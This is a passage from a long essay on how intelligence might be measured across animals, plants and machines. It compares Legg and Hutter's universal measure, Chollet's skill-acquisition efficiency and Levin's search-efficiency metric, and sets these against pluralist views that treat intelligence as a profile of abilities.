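C earns less than A and B in both environments, so it ranks below them under any positive weights. The rewards alone give a partial order, with A and B above C but unranked against each other. The weights turn this into a total order. C's place in the final ranking therefore reflects what the agents can do, while the order of A and B depends on the choice of machine. Supporters of the profile view call that order arbitrary, and *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) notes that adding up the rewards at all assumes that the environments can be compared.

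### How the choice of machine can fix the ranking

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that the effect could be large, and they described their results as "entirely negative".

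One of their proofs constructs an environment in which AIXI fails. The first action AIXI would take there leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then choose the weights so that this environment has, say, 99% of the total. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The other environments all keep some weight, so this weighting still counts as a universal measure.

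Another proof, by Leike and Hutter, shows that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the environments are weighted suitably. They construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the player acts as this agent would, but gives no further reward once the player acts differently. If that environment has enough weight, the best policy is to copy the agent unless the prospects are already very poor. If someone builds AIXI with those weights and then measures it with ordinary ones, it can score close to the minimum. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proves a similar result, that for any single environment one can choose a reference machine so that every agent's score depends, to within a tiny margin, only on its performance there.

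The toy ranking put C below A and B without relying on the weights, but only because the list contained just two environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can be ranked below another this way when all computable environments are included. If two agents ever act differently, some environment gives full reward for the first agent's choice at that point and nothing for the second's, and another environment does the reverse. So no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere, and any ranking depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

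### What a defender can reply

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these rigged machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine to use instead. In 2010 Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but proved that the method gives no stable answer. Another suggestion is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs, but someone still has to choose the standard machine. This rule may not exclude the rigged machines either. By Leike and Hutter's figures, if the threat has to work only on agents that expect at least a hundredth of the maximum reward, their machine needs just seven extra bits to run ordinary programs.

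A more practical reply is that the ranking may be stable across reasonable machines even if it isn't stable across all of them. Legg and Joel Veness tested this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) by turning the formula into a working test, with random programs from a very simple reference machine as the environments. The results stayed qualitatively the same when they made small changes to the machine. They were encouraged that it was "the first and only reference machine that we tried", but they also called it a single data point. Stability under small changes to one machine is weak evidence that the ranking would hold on a machine built on a different plan.

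A defender could use this idea as a rule and call one agent more intelligent than another only if it scores higher under every reasonable set of weights. In the toy case, A is more intelligent than B if every reasonable machine gives the first environment at least twice the weight of the second. This rule can settle many comparisons that rewards alone cannot. But it leaves some pairs of agents unranked unless the set of reasonable weights is narrow, and someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable.

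The defender can also restrict the environments to natural ones, such as those that agents meet. This would remove the eternal punishments on which Leike and Hutter's proofs depend, but it would also give up some of the neutrality that made the measure attractive. A bee and a raven meet different environments, so weights that suit one may be unfair to the other. Excluding every trap would also go too far, because nature has traps, such as a fatal berry, that no later reward can make up for.

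### A test for humans and a learning program

José Hernández-Orallo has probably done the most to turn these ideas into usable tests. His 1998 C-test consists of puzzles like those in IQ tests, such as finding the letter that follows a, d, g, j. He calculated the difficulty of each puzzle instead of estimating it from how many people get it wrong. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so he used a related measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. By this measure, the puzzle above has complexity 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has complexity 12. Each puzzle has one answer that is much simpler than its rivals, which makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a new C-test that takes language models as its reference and treats them as universal computers that use their written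 reasoning as working memory.

Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-test was that the test-taker only watches and predicts, whereas success in the world requires action. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an interactive test for any kind of subject. It starts with very simple environments and adapts their complexity and speed to the subject, and the tester can stop at any time. The score reflects how far the subject gets. The test uses only environments where an agent that acts at random earns nothing on average and no agent can get stuck with permanent reward or punishment. In *On the hunt for universal intelligence* (2011), one of the test's designers told a Spanish science news service that nobody had previously approached such a unified evaluation scientifically and that this was "a first step".

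A universal test in this sense gives every subject the same task but adapts the interface, the way the subject receives information and responds. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention a woman whom others assumed to be in a vegetative state until they realized she could spell out words by blinking. A fair interface must not reveal part of the solution or hide part of the task.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version on 20 people from a university department and on Q-learning, a standard program that estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation and corrects the estimate after every step. Each environment had between three and nine cells. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved among the cells in fixed repeating patterns and left rewards or penalties behind them. Subjects had to work out which figure was which while moving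 around. The people saw coloured squares and deliberately meaningless symbols, while the program received the same information as data. Each subject went through seven environments and made 350 moves in total.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and the program averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, which suggests that the test measured something real. The program had an advantage because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings beforehand and kept the best one.

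Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the test had failed to place humans and machines on one scale. They mainly blamed the universal distribution, which gives simple environments the most weight and so leaves little room for rich interaction. They wanted more weight on environments in which subjects build up knowledge, deal with others and face things that react to them. Two years later, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote that the prototype might still be a universal test, but that it "does not measure intelligence properly". They listed several possible reasons, including its simple patterns and its failure to adapt to the subject.

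The researchers judged that the test had failed because they already believed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Legg and Hutter had left open the possibility that humans would not score much higher than a learning program, so someone who followed their definition more strictly could have accepted the result. Rejecting it requires some other source of knowledge about who is more intelligent, so the scale alone can't settle the question. This need not rule out a single scale. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo observe that the first makers of thermometers worked without an exact definition of what they were measuring. But those makers could check their instruments against undisputed cases, such as ice and boiling water. There are few such cases when the subjects are as different as a person and a program, and using them to adjust the weights makes the scale less independent of human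 judgement. Hernández-Orallo has since described AI systems by 14 separate abilities instead, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

The computer scientist François Chollet objects to measuring how well a system performs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gets from what it already knows and what it experiences. His formula for a system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks, which he calls its scope, is:

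I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ], where Σ adds up over the courses of training C that bring the system to the required skill

Here θ is the level of skill required on the task, ω is the value the measurer places on reaching it, and p(C) is the probability of each course of training. P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and E for the relevant new information it receives while learning. GD, or generalization difficulty, is near 0 if what worked in training, together with the system's starting knowledge, nearly solves the final task, and near 1 if it hardly helps. Chollet measures P, E and GD with Kolmogorov complexity, as fractions of the length of the shortest good solution.

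Suppose two programs learn a new game to the same level, each with a generalization difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. One absorbs each lesson the first time, so its experience is 0.2. The other needs the same information repeatedly, and each repetition counts as new because the program hasn't absorbed it, so its experience is 0.5. The first program's intelligence on this game is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second's is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, even though both now play equally well.

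Under this formula, a program that could already play the game would score almost nothing, because it would have hardly anything left to generalize. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, would call an absurdly large table of precomputed answers highly intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. They leave efficiency out of their definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. But that example is about brain size, and Chollet is measuring information. The two sides are closer on learning, since quick learners also collect more reward under Legg and Hutter's formula, and they disagree mainly about the knowledge a system has before it starts.

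Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and climb well too, so a general measure of fitness makes sense among humans, but even a very fit person would be helpless on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are close to optimal at finding a short route between a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route. They are also far better at shape puzzles in two dimensions than in three, and can't solve them in four. Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence needs a scope, and that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective".

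A fair comparison between a person and a machine requires tasks that both can learn, a level of skill that both can reach and a control for what each already knows. Chollet suggests allowing only the knowledge that humans seem to have from birth about objects, beings with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He designed the ARC puzzles on this basis, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

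Chollet's formula thus gives a separate scale for each scope, and a pea and a child may share no scope. The formula is also hard to apply, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can calculate exactly. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, questions whether skill-acquisition efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence.

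### Measuring how much search a system avoids

A third proposal starts from living cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, treat intelligence as efficient search. To use their measure, one first describes a problem by listing the possible states, the moves between them and what each move costs, the moves that are impossible, what counts as better or worse, and how far ahead the system can look. One then compares the system with a blind searcher that makes random moves in the same problem:

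K = log₁₀ (τ_blind / τ_agent)

τ_blind is the average amount of a resource that the blind searcher uses to reach the goal, and τ_agent is the average amount the system itself uses. The resource can be time, energy or anything else that suits the problem. K (unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity) is 0 for a system that does no better than chance, 1 for one that is ten times as efficient, and 2 for one that is a hundred times as efficient. Unlike Romanes's numbers for animals, this scale has a meaningful zero and equal steps.

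Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that moves towards a chemical signal. From measurements of how amoebas wander without a signal, they estimate that a random walk would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds to reach food 100 micrometres, or ten cell lengths, away. An amoeba following the signal takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient, and K lies between 2.18 and 2.30. Another standard formula for random walks halves the random walk's time, which lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. The logarithm keeps such differences small, so the measure is fairly robust in this case.

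Their second example is much less stable. When Emmons-Bell and colleagues put planarian flatworms in a solution of barium chloride, most of the worms' heads disintegrated, but within 37 days the worms grew new heads that tolerated it. The new heads differed from normal ones in the activity of about 2,700 genes. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that the worm had to find the right combination of ten of these genes. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 such combinations, and they calculate that 100,000 stem cells, each trying one every 30 hours, would need about 6 × 10^27 seconds to try them all. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, which gives a K of about 21.

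Chis-Ciure and Levin call their figure conservative, but it depends heavily on the number of genes. If the worm had needed the right combination of only five genes, the same calculation would give a K of about 8.6, making the worm's feat roughly a trillion times less impressive. The experiments don't show how many genes had to change together, or that the worm's cells were searching through combinations at all.

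Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as its model of blind search, and say that it always belongs to one defined problem. They think that having to state both openly is one of its strengths. Because each K belongs to one problem, the worm's 21 and the amoeba's 2 don't show that the worm is more intelligent. The worm's number comes from choosing genes and the amoeba's from crossing a tenth of a millimetre, and an amoeba can't attempt the worm's problem because it has no head to regrow.

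## The view that intelligence is a profile and not a rank

Every attempt to put all agents on one scale has depended on a choice by the researchers. Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine, Chollet a scope, and Chis-Ciure and Levin a single defined problem. Supporters of the profile view think better mathematics will not remove this choice, because intelligence consists of many separate abilities and nothing in nature determines how to combine them into one score. They would describe a bee, a child or a chess program by listing what it can do and how well.

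### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the cognitive scientist Aaron Sloman proposed surveying the whole range of possible "behaving systems", both animals and machines, classifying what each can and cannot do, and then explaining why. He complained that people instead kept looking for one sharp line between things with minds and things without, and arguing about where to draw it. He described the range as a space with many divisions, and Halina takes this description as the model for studying intelligence.

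Sloman later paired the space of designs with a space of niches, which are sets of requirements that a design may have to meet. Many designs can succeed, in different ways, and comparing them usually means working out trade-offs on several dimensions. For example, a bicycle and a lorry are both good designs, and which is better depends on the load and the type of road.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that if intelligence had a single dimension, someone should be able to rank animals as different as a dolphin, a parrot, an octopus and a horse from least to most intelligent, but nobody has scientific evidence for any such order. He thinks zoologists have found too many differences in how animals think for them all to be equally intelligent, and if they share a general intelligence, nobody has a measure of it. A squirrel can remember for years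 where it left several thousand acorns, though many of its other mental abilities are much weaker than a human's. Kelly compares an intelligence to a symphony, which varies in pitch, tempo and colour as well as in loudness.

The challenge shows how little anyone knows, but it proves less than Kelly thinks. Nobody could rank the stars by distance before the nineteenth century, but the stars still differed in distance. Kelly also passes quickly over the idea that the animals are equally intelligent, which the psychologist Euan Macphail defended for vertebrates other than humans. A writer in The New Atlantis who liked Kelly's essay asked whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is more intelligent, given that dogs read human gestures better than chimpanzees do and crows use tools better than dogs do. He concluded that the question had no real meaning. In a postscript he admitted that people who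 do well at some mental tasks tend to do well at others, but said that this didn't affect his point. Judging whether it does takes a more careful argument than Kelly's.

### An argument in five steps

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, supply one. They are philosophers, and they start from nearly the same definition as Legg and Hutter but reach the opposite conclusion. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

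1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. A system can be good at one kind of goal in one kind of environment and bad at others. There are a great many kinds of each, so intelligence varies along a great many dimensions.
3. There is no privileged way to sort goals and environments into kinds, or to decide how much each kind counts.
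4. Abilities are often only weakly correlated, especially across species, so strength in one says little about strength in another.
5. Any single number would therefore rest on arbitrary choices and lose a great deal of information.

One could measure intelligence by listing every type of mental task, weighting each, and combining the scores with a formula that penalizes any system that is very bad at something important. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that such a model, Model X, might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but someone else could build a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

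Weighting every ability equally would not help, because the result would depend on how finely one divides the abilities. Vision counts for a third of the total if the list is vision, language and arithmetic, but for three fifths if one splits vision into recognizing faces, judging distances and telling colours apart. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that leaving vision out would ignore a huge part of most people's thinking, since picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complicated processing, but that it's far from clear that vision should be grouped with solving verbal puzzles.

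Using humans as the standard doesn't settle how much each ability should count either. Humans learn language easily but are poor at abstract logic and can hold very little in mind at once. They can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that calling a computer stupid because it can't work in a desert without power is about as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for being bad at echolocation.

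The argument depends on step 4. If whoever was better at one ability were better at all of them, every set of weights would give the same order, and it wouldn't matter that the choice of weights was arbitrary. Step 4 is doubtful among humans, because scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists summarize this with a general factor, a statistical variable that accounts for what the scores share. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks that humans have several distinct kinds of intelligence, but their better reply is that the correlation holds at most within one species. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests, but this alone doesn't show that they have the other abilities that usually go with a high score in a person. So the argument is strong against ranking a person, a bee and a program together,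 but much weaker against comparing people with each other.

A defender of a single scale will dispute step 3, since Legg and Hutter offer a principle for setting the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that any attempt at an unbiased weighting is either hopeless or liable to produce many equally plausible composites. They assert this more than they prove it, but Leike and Hutter's results on reference machines support it well. The toy case with agents A and B also supports it, since swapping two complexities was enough to reverse their order.

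### Familiar and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that machines will pass through a humanlike stage, although many people discussing AI assume that machines will move up a single scale from narrow skills through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. She describes "savant systems", which far exceed humans at some things and fall below them at others, and includes chatbots among them. To behave just like a normal human, such a system would have to get better at some things and worse at others.

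Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider, but note that someone who believes in a single scale could accept the same point. Such a person could say that a savant system might match a human overall with a different mix of abilities, just as anyone who climbs a mountain must pass three-quarters of its height, even by an unusual path. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the single scale as well, because without a privileged set of weights for the different abilities, the mountain has no definite summit or three-quarters mark.

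Chilson and Schwitzgebel also worry about the word "savant", which people have long used to stereotype autistic people. They use the terms "familiar intelligence" and "strange intelligence" instead. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it thinks like "us", and they insist that whoever uses the term should say who "we" are, since a hunter-gatherer's way of thinking may be less familiar to a college student than a classmate's. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same means. Turing's test checks only for outward familiarity in conversation. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, but even an octopus has to move about, find food and mate, as people do, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel count AI as the strangest intelligence that people have met so far.

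Familiarity comes in degrees, so minds can still be ranked by it. But this ranking by resemblance is different from a ranking by capability, because a very strange mind can also be very capable.

The distinction matters most for how people interpret mistakes. Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet an image-recognition program will confidently mislabel it. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They add that an excellent result on one kind of test doesn't show broad ability either.

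They go further and predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and AI architectures differ. The prediction may be right, but it doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions, because one system could lead on all of them.

### Realists, pluralists and those in between

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard describe a deeper disagreement, between realists and pluralists. Realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity that science can discover, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that comparing the overall intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless.

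Pluralists and realists can disagree about what the same animal is doing. The desert ant finds its way home by distance and direction, which works well on bare ground but would work very badly in a forest. The pluralist concludes that no method of navigation is best everywhere. The realist answers that ants and humans have different solutions to the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty. The pluralist replies that human analysts made up this problem afterwards and that the ant is not trying to solve it.

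Octopuses cause a similar dispute because much of their neural processing takes place in their arms. Pluralists ask where the octopus's intelligence is located, and realists can reply that a single computation may be spread over eight arms. Realists also point to physics, where universal laws hold despite the variety of things they produce. Pluralists object that this comparison assumes what is in dispute, that intelligence has universal building blocks.

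In their weaker forms these positions are easier to combine. Oldenburg and colleagues allow that someone who believes in one underlying process may still test abilities separately, because a universal test isn't feasible yet. Someone else may believe in many kinds of intelligence and try to break each one down into simple algorithms. A researcher can also say only that one system is "more intelligent at task T", without making a broader claim. Hernández-Orallo's shift from universal tests to separate abilities seems to be a move in this direction. Realism about intelligence, even belief in a single best algorithm, does not require ranking all systems on a single scale, because, as Oldenburg and colleagues note, different systems might be the best possible for different amounts of memory or energy.

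Some pluralists think that mathematics has ruled out a best algorithm. Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method is better than any other across all possible problems. Suppose a learner sees the digits 0, 0, 0 and must guess whether the next is 0 or 1. Half of all sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1. If every sequence counts equally, a learner who expects the pattern to continue does no better than one who expects it to break. Edmonds and Gershenson conclude that intelligence is always relative to goals and surroundings and is not "an ordinal quality, with humans having the most".

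But hardly anyone needs to do well across all possible problems. Most possible sequences have no pattern, whereas the real world has regularities, such as day following night. If patterned worlds count for more than patternless ones, some learners are better than others. The theorems show that a general ranking needs an assumption about what the world is like, and Legg and Hutter state theirs openly when they give simple environments more weight. That assumption still needs a defence, and the theorems don't rule one out.

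### The wasp that repeated itself

Halina reaches the profile view from animal research. She calls the division between intelligent animals and those that run on instinct and learned associations the Standard View. The usual example is the digger wasp, *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. When the French naturalist Jean Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside, she put it back at the entrance and went in to check again. Fabre reported in 1879 that he had done this forty times with the same result.

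H. G. Wells and his co-authors retold the wasp's story in a popular science book, and Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett later made it famous among people who study the mind. Hofstadter rated the wasp one step above a stuck record. Writers now use "sphexish" for behaviour that looks clever until a small change shows it to be mechanical.

The evidence for the story is poor. Fabre noted that some wasps of the same species didn't keep repeating the check. When George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment, their wasps adjusted after a few trials. Other experimenters saw longer runs of repetition, but those wasps also adjusted eventually. The repeated checks may even be useful to the wasp. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found no experiment later than 1985. He concludes that the results don't support the moral people draw from them, and notes that people keep retelling the anecdote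 anyway.

Halina finds similar trouble with other examples of supposedly rigid behaviour. A review of nearly 150 years of research found that nest building in birds involves several forms of learning, although many people suppose it is purely instinctive. Newly hatched ducklings follow the first suitable moving thing they see, which seems mechanical. But ducklings shown a pair of objects that were alike later preferred new pairs that were also alike, and those shown mismatched pairs preferred mismatched ones. They seem to have learned a relation and applied it to objects they had never seen.

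Understanding is also hard to distinguish from rule-learning in humans. In the trap-tube test, an animal has to get food out of a transparent tube without letting it drop into a trap. Psychologists use the test to find out whether the animal understands why things fall or has only learned a rule. When they gave the task to adult humans, the results also looked more like rule-following. The adults presumably knew that unsupported objects fall, but a rule was enough for the task. Learning associations is also linked to differences in general intelligence between people. Kaufman and colleagues found that skill at it predicted the general factor independently of working memory and mental speed.

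Halina concludes that Dennett's Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures, as people usually describe them, are a fiction. Dennett could answer that his types are nested, so he always expected humans to have instincts and habits too. That reply would preserve the order of the types, but not the idea that the lower types are rigid and stupid. Halina's evidence doesn't rule out rigid behaviour. A desert ant that is carried to a new spot, for example, runs off in the wrong direction. Halina accepts such cases and says only that they are unlikely to make up everything an animal does.

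### Why more of an ability can be worse

Halina objects to ranking creatures by how much of each ability they have, whatever mechanisms produce it, because more is often not better. A woman known as AJ, the first person diagnosed with highly superior autobiographical memory, could recall every day of her life for decades. She described it as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting", and people with this condition tend to suffer from obsessive thoughts and find it hard to attend to the present. Forgetting helps people generalize, because someone who remembers every detail may expect incidental details of one case to recur in the next. Some people with very poor memory for their own lives seem to be unusually good at abstract thinking.

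Problem-solving involves a trade-off between exploring new possibilities and exploiting known ones. Gopnik and colleagues found that children do better than adults on some problems that require an unfamiliar idea, because adults stick to familiar ideas even when the evidence favours the new one. The adult habit is safer if the familiar answer is good enough. Halina argues that intelligent behaviour requires balancing the two, and that the right balance depends on the creature's surroundings and history.

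This is a good objection to adding up memory, speed and curiosity as if more of each were always better. It works less well against Legg and Hutter, who measure success instead of abilities, so if a perfect memory gets in an agent's way, the agent's score falls. Halina's trade-offs still matter, because a balance of abilities that suits a stable environment will do badly in one that keeps changing, and someone has to decide how much weight each environment gets.

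### Studying abilities without defining intelligence

Halina concludes that researchers should compare particular abilities instead of asking which species is more intelligent. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, can find thousands of seeds they have stored, but they are no better than related birds, and sometimes worse, at remembering colours or where other birds hid food. Studies of great-tailed grackles found that flexible birds were not especially good or fast at solving problems. A single score for either species would not have shown this.

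She also recommends looking at mistakes. Two pupils may both get nine sums out of ten right by quite different methods, and the sum each gets wrong may show which method they used. Animals' characteristic errors can likewise reveal how they think in a way that pass marks cannot. Halina mentions a similar proposal by Starzak and Gray for studying how animals understand causes. They ask where an animal gets its information about causes, how well it combines that information, and how explicit its understanding is, so the answer needn't be a plain yes or no.

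Halina keeps "intelligence" as an umbrella term that points researchers towards a group of interesting phenomena. She follows the philosopher Colin Allen, who argued in 2017 that scientists need not define such terms before they start, just as people could investigate soft yellow metal without first agreeing on exact definitions of "soft", "yellow" and "metal". Gold turned out to be a single element, which chemists can now define exactly, but jade turned out to be two different minerals that look alike. Starting without a definition is sensible, but it leaves open whether intelligence will turn out to be one thing, like gold, or several, like jade, and a realist could follow the same advice.

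In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam make the bolder claim that intelligence is a label for a jumble of independent traits that helped human ancestors survive, and that, like a rainbow, it depends on the observer. People apply the label when something solves a problem in a way that surprises them. They are impressed when a ground squirrel rubs chewed rattlesnake skin on its fur to disguise its scent, but not when it freezes in front of a car, although both habits normally protect it from predators.

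Surprise may well explain when people call something intelligent, but the abilities need not depend on anyone watching. Desmond and Haslam themselves note that *Portia* spiders were planning routes to their prey long before this surprised any scientist. Their view that the traits are independent also needs qualifying, since they say that the traits develop together in humans, which makes one a good clue to the others.

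### Whether the word still means anything

The profile view could make "intelligence" an empty word. If there is no common standard and each creature is judged in its own setting, then every species that has survived seems to count as intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues concede this about pluralism, writing that a concept that applies to everything "explains nothing". They suggest that pluralists may do better to ask other questions, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is or how innovative it is.

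A pluralist can define intelligence broadly without making the word useless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition requires a system to use information to achieve goals, so a flatworm's ability to regrow its tail doesn't count merely because it helps the worm survive. Some very simple systems will still qualify, but a word that applies to almost everything can be useful if the things it describes differ enough. Every physical object has a shape, and people still learn something when they hear that one is round and another is flat. Similarly, calling both a bee and a person intelligent tells people little, but their two profiles are informative. The objection that the word becomes too broad does succeed against anyone who wants the word alone to separate clever creatures from the rest while also refusing to set a common standard.

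Another objection is that people use composite scores all the time. Decathlon judges add up points for running, jumping and throwing, and the Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. In both cases somebody chose the weights, and the results are still useful. A pluralist's best reply is that such scores have agreed components and an agreed purpose. Decathletes know the points table before they start training, and nobody claims that the winner has the most of some natural quantity called athleticism. One could build an intelligence index in the same way, for a stated purpose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument would refute only the claim that the index measured how intelligent things really are.

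Kelly says that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. This claim is hardest to defend when one agent is better at everything. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's CITP, uses baseball to show why Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow. A centre fielder has to run, throw, hit accurately and hit hard, and every major league centre fielder is far better than the blogger at all four. The blogger can call them better centre fielders without deciding how much each skill counts, just as agent C ranked below A and B in the toy case.

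Kelly expects that no mind will ever lead on every ability, because engineers can't make a thing best at everything at once. No single machine, for example, beats an average person at every physical task. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that he has mistaken limits on evolved brains for limits on intelligence in general. A commenter on the Princeton post raised the better objection that people know what skills a centre fielder needs but may not know all the components of intelligence. An agent that leads on every ability anyone has listed might trail on one that nobody has thought of. That is a good reason to say "better at everything on this list", which is still a meaningful ranking.

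One agent can rank above another without leading on every ability. Suppose P scores 90 on ninety-nine abilities and 40 on the last, while Q scores 50 on all hundred. If the last ability carries a share *w* of the total weight, P's score is 90 − 50*w* and Q's is 50, so Q comes out ahead only if *w* is more than 0.8. People who disagree about the exact weights can therefore still rank P higher, as long as they agree that the last ability is worth less than four times as much as all the others together. For profiles as lopsided as a squirrel's and a chess program's, the pluralist is right that the order depends on who sets the weights. The Princeton blogger expects machines to overtake people on more and more of the dimensions, with no single date on which they become more intelligent.

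## Whether plants and single cells are intelligent

A pea plant's shoots find light, its roots find water and its tendrils find something to climb. Biologists disagree about whether any of these abilities belong in a profile of intelligence. They disagree about whether responsiveness alone counts as intelligence, and about whether plants and single cells do more than respond. Experiments are mainly useful for answering the second question.

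### The case for including them

The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas has argued since 1999 that plants are intelligent. He uses David Stenhouse's definition of intelligence as "adaptively variable behavior within the lifetime of the individual", which Stenhouse proposed when writing about animals. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* defines behaviour as everything a plant does in response to a change in a signal, and counts a behaviour as adaptive if it makes a wild plant more likely to survive. Plants respond largely by growing, so growth makes up much of their behaviour.

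Many of the examples involve foraging. A root that grows into a pocket of nitrate puts out many side roots there and few in the poor soil around it. A shoot that detects far-red light reflected by its neighbours' leaves lengthens before they have shaded it. Two genetically identical plants can therefore end up with quite different bodies, each suited to its own patch of ground. Dodder, a parasitic vine, makes almost no food itself and has to find a host. According to *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a review of the debate, it uses airborne chemicals to find possible hosts and judge how good they are.

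In *Plant intelligence dux*, Trewavas blames the widespread doubt about plant intelligence on "animal-tinted glasses". He argues that people recognize intelligence by movement at an animal's pace, but plants need water from the soil and never came under evolutionary pressure to move around. In 1990 his research group developed a way to watch calcium levels change inside plant cells, and found that touch or blue light changed them in less than an estimated tenth of a second. Plants can therefore respond quickly, but so can smoke alarms, so speed alone does not show intelligence.

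The philosopher Fred Adams argued that plants cannot think because they respond to the here and now in a fixed way. The philosophers Paco Calvo and Miguel Segundo-Ortin replied that some plant movements anticipate events and aim at goals. The leaves of one Mediterranean mallow follow the sun by day and turn at night to face where it will rise, and they continue for a few days without any sun to follow. In Calvo's laboratory, the shoots of climbing beans swung in a different pattern when a pole was nearby. The mallow's movement is good evidence of anticipation, but an internal clock that sunlight resets could produce it. The beans may be responding to something already present, because a pole changes the light around them.

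Pamela Lyon and Michael Levin extend the claim to all cells. In their research programme, basal cognition, they look for simple forms of perception, memory and decision in organisms without nervous systems. Their theory is that brains elaborated abilities that cells already had. Lyon often discusses bacteria. *E. coli* swims in short straight runs and tumbles between them, which turns it in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is higher than it was a few seconds ago. Chemical tags on its receptors provide the brief memory that this comparison requires.

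Levin, who also helped devise the search-efficiency measure, counts a system as intelligent to the extent that it can reach the same end by different means. When his group scrambled the positions of the eyes, jaws and nostrils in tadpoles, the organs moved along unusual paths and still produced largely normal frog faces. When the group briefly disrupted the electrical communication between cells in pieces of flatworm, some pieces grew a head at each end. Pieces that the group later cut from these worms also grew two heads in plain water, though their genes had not changed. Levin infers that the tissue stores a target shape that experimenters can rewrite. The experiments show that tissue can correct errors that embryos would rarely, if ever, meet in nature, but not whether the stored shape is a goal or just a stable state of a chemical and electrical network. It isn't obvious what observation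 would settle that question.

### Signals, growth and inherited rules

In 2007, 36 plant scientists published a letter against "plant neurobiology", the name some researchers had given to the study of plant signalling and behaviour. According to The Scientist's *Can Plants Learn to Associate Stimuli with Reward?*, both camps agreed that plants have no neurons or brains but respond in complicated, poorly understood ways. They disagreed about whether words such as "choose" and "intelligent" should apply to plants.

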